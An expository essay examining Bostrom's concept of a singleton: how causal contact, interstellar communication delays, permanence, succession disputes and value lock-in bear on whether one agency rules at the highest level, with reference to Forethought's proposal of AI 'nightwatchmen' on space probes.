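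A world market is not a single decision-making agency, though it can look like one. When a harvest fails, the price of wheat rises, bakers use less of it and farmers plant more, as if someone had decided to save wheat. But the buyers and sellers want different things, and nobody forms a view about the harvest on behalf of them all. The market also relies on governments to enforce contracts, and any of them can close its borders. The market does solve an enormous coordination problem every day by matching what people make to what others want, and a defender of the coordination test might cite this in its favor. But it cannot end an arms race, and its sellers will supply weapons to both sides. If one company bought up everything and set every price, the world might have a single decision-making agency, but it would be the company rather than the market.

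## How far and how long the unity must hold

A world government, or a company that owned everything on Earth, might not be a singleton, because independent colonies or alien civilisations could exist elsewhere. Under Bostrom's two rules about space, these disqualify it if they are within reach, but not if they are out of causal contact, meaning that neither side can affect the other.

A government can therefore gain or lose the status without changing. Suppose a world government also rules a city on Mars, and the city declares independence and is let go. The same ministries go on collecting the same taxes on Earth, but the government is no longer a singleton. If the Martians abandoned their city and returned to Earth a century later, it would become one again.

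A colony can become reachable without any change in its politics. Suppose settlers on a distant planet have governed themselves for centuries, and no ship can make the journey between them and Earth. Then someone on Earth builds a faster ship. By the strict standard of physics, the two places were in causal contact all along, since a radio message could have crossed the gap. By a practical standard, they were as separate as China and Peru in 1400, when neither could affect the other. Bostrom's phrase "within reach" suggests the practical standard, under which Earth's government stops being a singleton when the ship is ready, before it departs.

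A world government would not be a singleton if there were aliens within reach, even undiscovered ones, so no government could be completely sure that it was one. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this possibility as remote. According to the best models its authors knew of, humanity's descendants will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years.

The expansion of the universe will eventually cut off contact between clusters of galaxies, whatever technology anyone invents. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* predicts that this will happen in about 120 billion years. Two rival governments in two different clusters would then each become a singleton, and a government that had ruled both clusters would split in two.

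Contact can also fail in one direction before the other. A distant colony might receive a message from home but be unable to get a reply back, because the space between them would have expanded too much in the meantime. If a civilisation expanded at more than about a quarter of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupied could never reach its home galaxy. An independent colony there could never threaten the home government, but something the home government had already sent might threaten the colony. Bostrom's rules do not cover this case. Perhaps the home government could be a singleton while the colony's was not.

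### Orders that take years to arrive

Even a colony that wants to stay under the same government has to cope with communication delays. A signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on its distance from Earth. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a colonist there who asked Earth a question would wait over eight years for the answer.

The Space Review points out that orders in older empires could also arrive after the situation had changed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an article about governing space, cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, such as the sailing time from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star would take about seventeen times as long, and it is unclear how quickly cohesion declines as messages get slower.

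An agency can stay unified even if its parts take time to communicate. Signals between the parts of a human brain take time too, but they are fast compared with most of the events a person has to respond to. An assembly with members at two neighbouring stars could hold five rounds of debate in a little over 40 years. That would be fast enough to prepare for a danger 200 years away, but too slow for an epidemic. The assembly could decide matters that can wait and leave urgent ones to each colony.

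A colony can handle matters locally and still be subordinate to the centre. A governor in nineteenth-century Sydney often had to act before London knew of a problem, but London could recall him, and he would have gone. The centre is still at the highest level if the colony would obey its orders when they arrived. The layout of communications does not show whether the colony would obey; as *From territorial scale to distributed agency* puts it, a network diagram "cannot tell you whether its nodes can refuse orders".

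Irreversible decisions are more troublesome. If a colony has three years to decide whether to destroy an approaching alien spacecraft, Earth's opinion will arrive too late, and no later order can undo the destruction. The colony has the final say on something important, unless it is only carrying out earlier instructions.

Carrying out an old decision can look much like making a new one. Suppose two captains leave port with identical sealed orders from their admiral to turn south if the enemy has taken the straits and otherwise to sail on. They lose contact, find the enemy in the straits, and both turn south. So far they have only carried out the admiral's one decision. Then each meets a boat full of refugees, a situation the orders don't cover. One captain takes the refugees aboard, while the other fears disease and sails past. Neither has disobeyed, but the captains are now two separate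 decision-makers, each of whom has made a decision of their own.

Distant branches of a civilisation would be in the captains' position. Better orders would let them go longer without deciding anything for themselves, and very good orders might take the form of a mind. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could store its goals as one or more minds able to judge new situations. An institution with complicated goals would probably prefer distant AI systems to refer unclear cases to a central interpreter, as far as the speed of light allowed. Branches too far away to ask would need to judge for themselves. If two branches met again after developing different procedures, they could settle the differences with an algorithm fixed in advance.

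Copies of one mind might well have agreed about the refugees if they had all seen the same boat. But even under a perfect plan, each branch will learn things that the others don't know, so the branches could work against each other despite having the same aims, like the cultures that knew about a comet and a faulty rocket. Branches that follow one plan are therefore a single decision-making agency only while they can revise it together, or while somebody can revise it for all of them.

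Forethought's article proposes a government designed for these conditions. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, the neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years, so the threat of punishment would be a weak deterrent. Instead, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" powerful enough to defeat anyone in the probe's colony. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing other people's territory, endangering the universe and causing astronomical suffering. It would also stop any probe from leaving the colony without a copy of itself. In all other matters, the colonists would govern themselves.

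The nightwatchmen resemble the satellites that destroyed nuclear rockets, except that people could change the code. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, messages would carry it from star to star, and each nightwatchman would begin to enforce it. As long as the messages got through and the voters could add enough to the code, the voters and the nightwatchmen together could be a single, very slow agency. But Forethought notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually stop messages from the centre from reaching distant settlements. Each nightwatchman would then keep enforcing the last version it received, and nobody could change the code for all of them.

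### A supremacy that may end

Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allow it to stop internal challenges from emerging. The word "might" implies that permanence is not part of his definition. At least one later wording does require the agency to prevent threats to its supremacy permanently.

That requirement would make the concept very hard to use. If a world government ruled for 10,000 years and then fell, it would never have been a singleton, and nobody living under it could have known. The requirement is also extremely hard to meet. A government with a 1 per cent chance of falling each century would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be roughly 1 in 14,000 per century.

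A government can also become more secure after it has united the world. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) imagines leaders of a world government who can at first secure their power for only 10 years. They use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on, which the essay calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The world would have a single decision-making agency from the start, even though its leaders could at first count on only a decade.

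Another objection concerns one of the powers Bostrom lists, the ability to prevent "any threats" to the singleton's existence. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) argues that probably no agency could have this power. It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat is inevitable for every possible agency. No agency could cause such a threat, because that agency could have avoided it by acting differently.

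No agency can prevent every threat to itself if even one is coming that nobody can survive. The end of the universe is the most likely candidate for such a threat. In a heat death, nothing can process information any more. In a Big Rip, the expansion of the universe tears everything into particles and radiation, and in a Big Crunch, everything collapses to a point. Another candidate is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at the speed of light and may destroy whatever it meets.

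The objection succeeds against the literal wording, even without cosmology. A world government in 1900 could not have deflected a large comet, but it would still have been the highest decision-maker in the world. A threat to an agency's supremacy, unlike a threat to its survival, must come from someone who can take over decisions that the agency now makes.

Vacuum decay, for example, could be either kind of threat. Forethought's article on nightwatchmen cites, in a note, Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger it deliberately. If so, a rebel who could set it off could blackmail the government, which might then have to share its power. A bubble that formed naturally would give nobody this leverage. It seems best to read Bostrom's phrase as being about other agents, so that a singleton can have the power it describes and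 still come to an end. Even on this reading, the phrase requires more than unity does, since the government whose palace guard could depose it was still one government.

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubts that anyone could stay supreme without continued effort. A singleton would still have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for dangers it could not fully model. A commenter on the essay objects that "singleton" suggests an eternal, unchanging agent, and proposes "Lonelyton" for a single highest-level agency that has effective control of its domain but may not last. The commenter's examples include Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire, each relative to a smaller world.

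This is very close to Bostrom's definition, except that it omits the power to prevent threats. Anyone who thinks his definition leaves open whether a singleton is permanent hardly needs the new word. The historical examples are also doubtful, because neither Rome nor the British Empire was supreme over everyone within reach. Rome had Parthia on its eastern border, and the British Empire had to worry about France and Russia. If we shrink the "world" until it excludes every rival, almost any state qualifies.

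### Successors and civil wars

Most governments have outlived the people who first ran them, and a new leader changes a government's goals without changing how many governments there are. *AGI and Lock-in* reports the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. A world dictatorship whose new ruler reversed every policy of the old one would still be a single agency, as a republic is after an election.

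The number of agencies does change if two people claim the succession and neither gives way. Suppose a world dictator dies and two generals each take half of the army. For three months each general governs the territory his troops hold, and then one wins. The world is multipolar during the war, because there are two agencies at the highest level. Before and after the war there is only one. People might disagree about whether the winner's government is the old singleton or a new one. Bostrom's definition does not require an answer, because it describes a world order at a particular time.

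A historian covering a whole millennium could reasonably ignore the three months. Historians do not usually say that the Roman Empire ceased to exist in AD 69, when four men held the title of emperor in one year.

But a short war could have permanent effects in an age of space travel. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. If the losing general launched a few before he surrendered, the winner might never catch them, and independent colonies could grow up around other stars. The risk would be much smaller if the old dictator had already settled everywhere the spacecraft could go.

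### One agency and a settled future

The general's ships might settle an important question about the future without uniting anybody. Lock-in occurs when an important feature of the long-term future becomes very unlikely to change. It is easy to confuse with unity because an unbeatable world government is the most obvious way to cause lock-in.

*Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) includes a singleton in its definition of value lock-in. If an artificial general intelligence forms a singleton and its values stay the same over time, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that began on Earth.

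*AGI and Lock-in*, which Jess Riedel later wrote with Finnveden and Shulman, defines lock-in without requiring a singleton. A feature is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction would be one example, though it would leave no human agency.

In another of their examples, which is close to the opposite of a singleton, many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions, and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This could happen quickly. Suppose two fleets leave Earth in year 0, travel in opposite directions at half the speed of light, and never stop. If one sends the other a question in year 100, by Earth's calendar, the question arrives in year 300 and the answer gets back in year 900. If the first fleet immediately sends another question, the answer doesn't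 arrive until year 8100.

Before the launches, life from Earth might have ended up under one agency or many, but afterwards it can only end up under many. The launches therefore lock in the absence of a singleton. Riedel's earlier definition does not cover this, because there is no singleton to have stable values.

Unity and lock-in can therefore occur together, separately or not at all.

| | Long-term future largely open | Important features locked in |
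|---|---|---|
| One agency at the top | A world dictator who may step down or have a change of heart | A machine that enforces a fixed constitution |
| Many agencies at the top | Today's world | Star systems that nobody can conquer |

*Persistent Path-Dependence* considers the possibility that star systems are always much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever first received one could then keep it indefinitely, even if no single agency ruled all the owners. The owners might trade some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. If settlers kept whatever they reached first, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would stay strong. If someone auctioned the stars, the richest groups at the time would have the advantage.

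The essay also allows that unity under a world dictator would not necessarily lock in one particular future, since the dictator might give up power or think hard about their values. But it argues that this is not very reassuring. Unity can still make lock-in more likely, because dictators often want to keep their power and a world dictator would never have to defend a moral opinion against anyone who disagreed.

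A singleton could also lock in some features and leave others open. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A world republic of this kind might be almost certain to survive, although nobody could predict what its voters would decide.

A single agency could lock in an arrangement that outlasts it. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system and the galaxies had drifted out of contact. The division of the galaxies would remain because nobody could travel between them to change it. Each galaxy might then unite under its own government, and by Bostrom's rule about causal contact, each of those governments could be a singleton.
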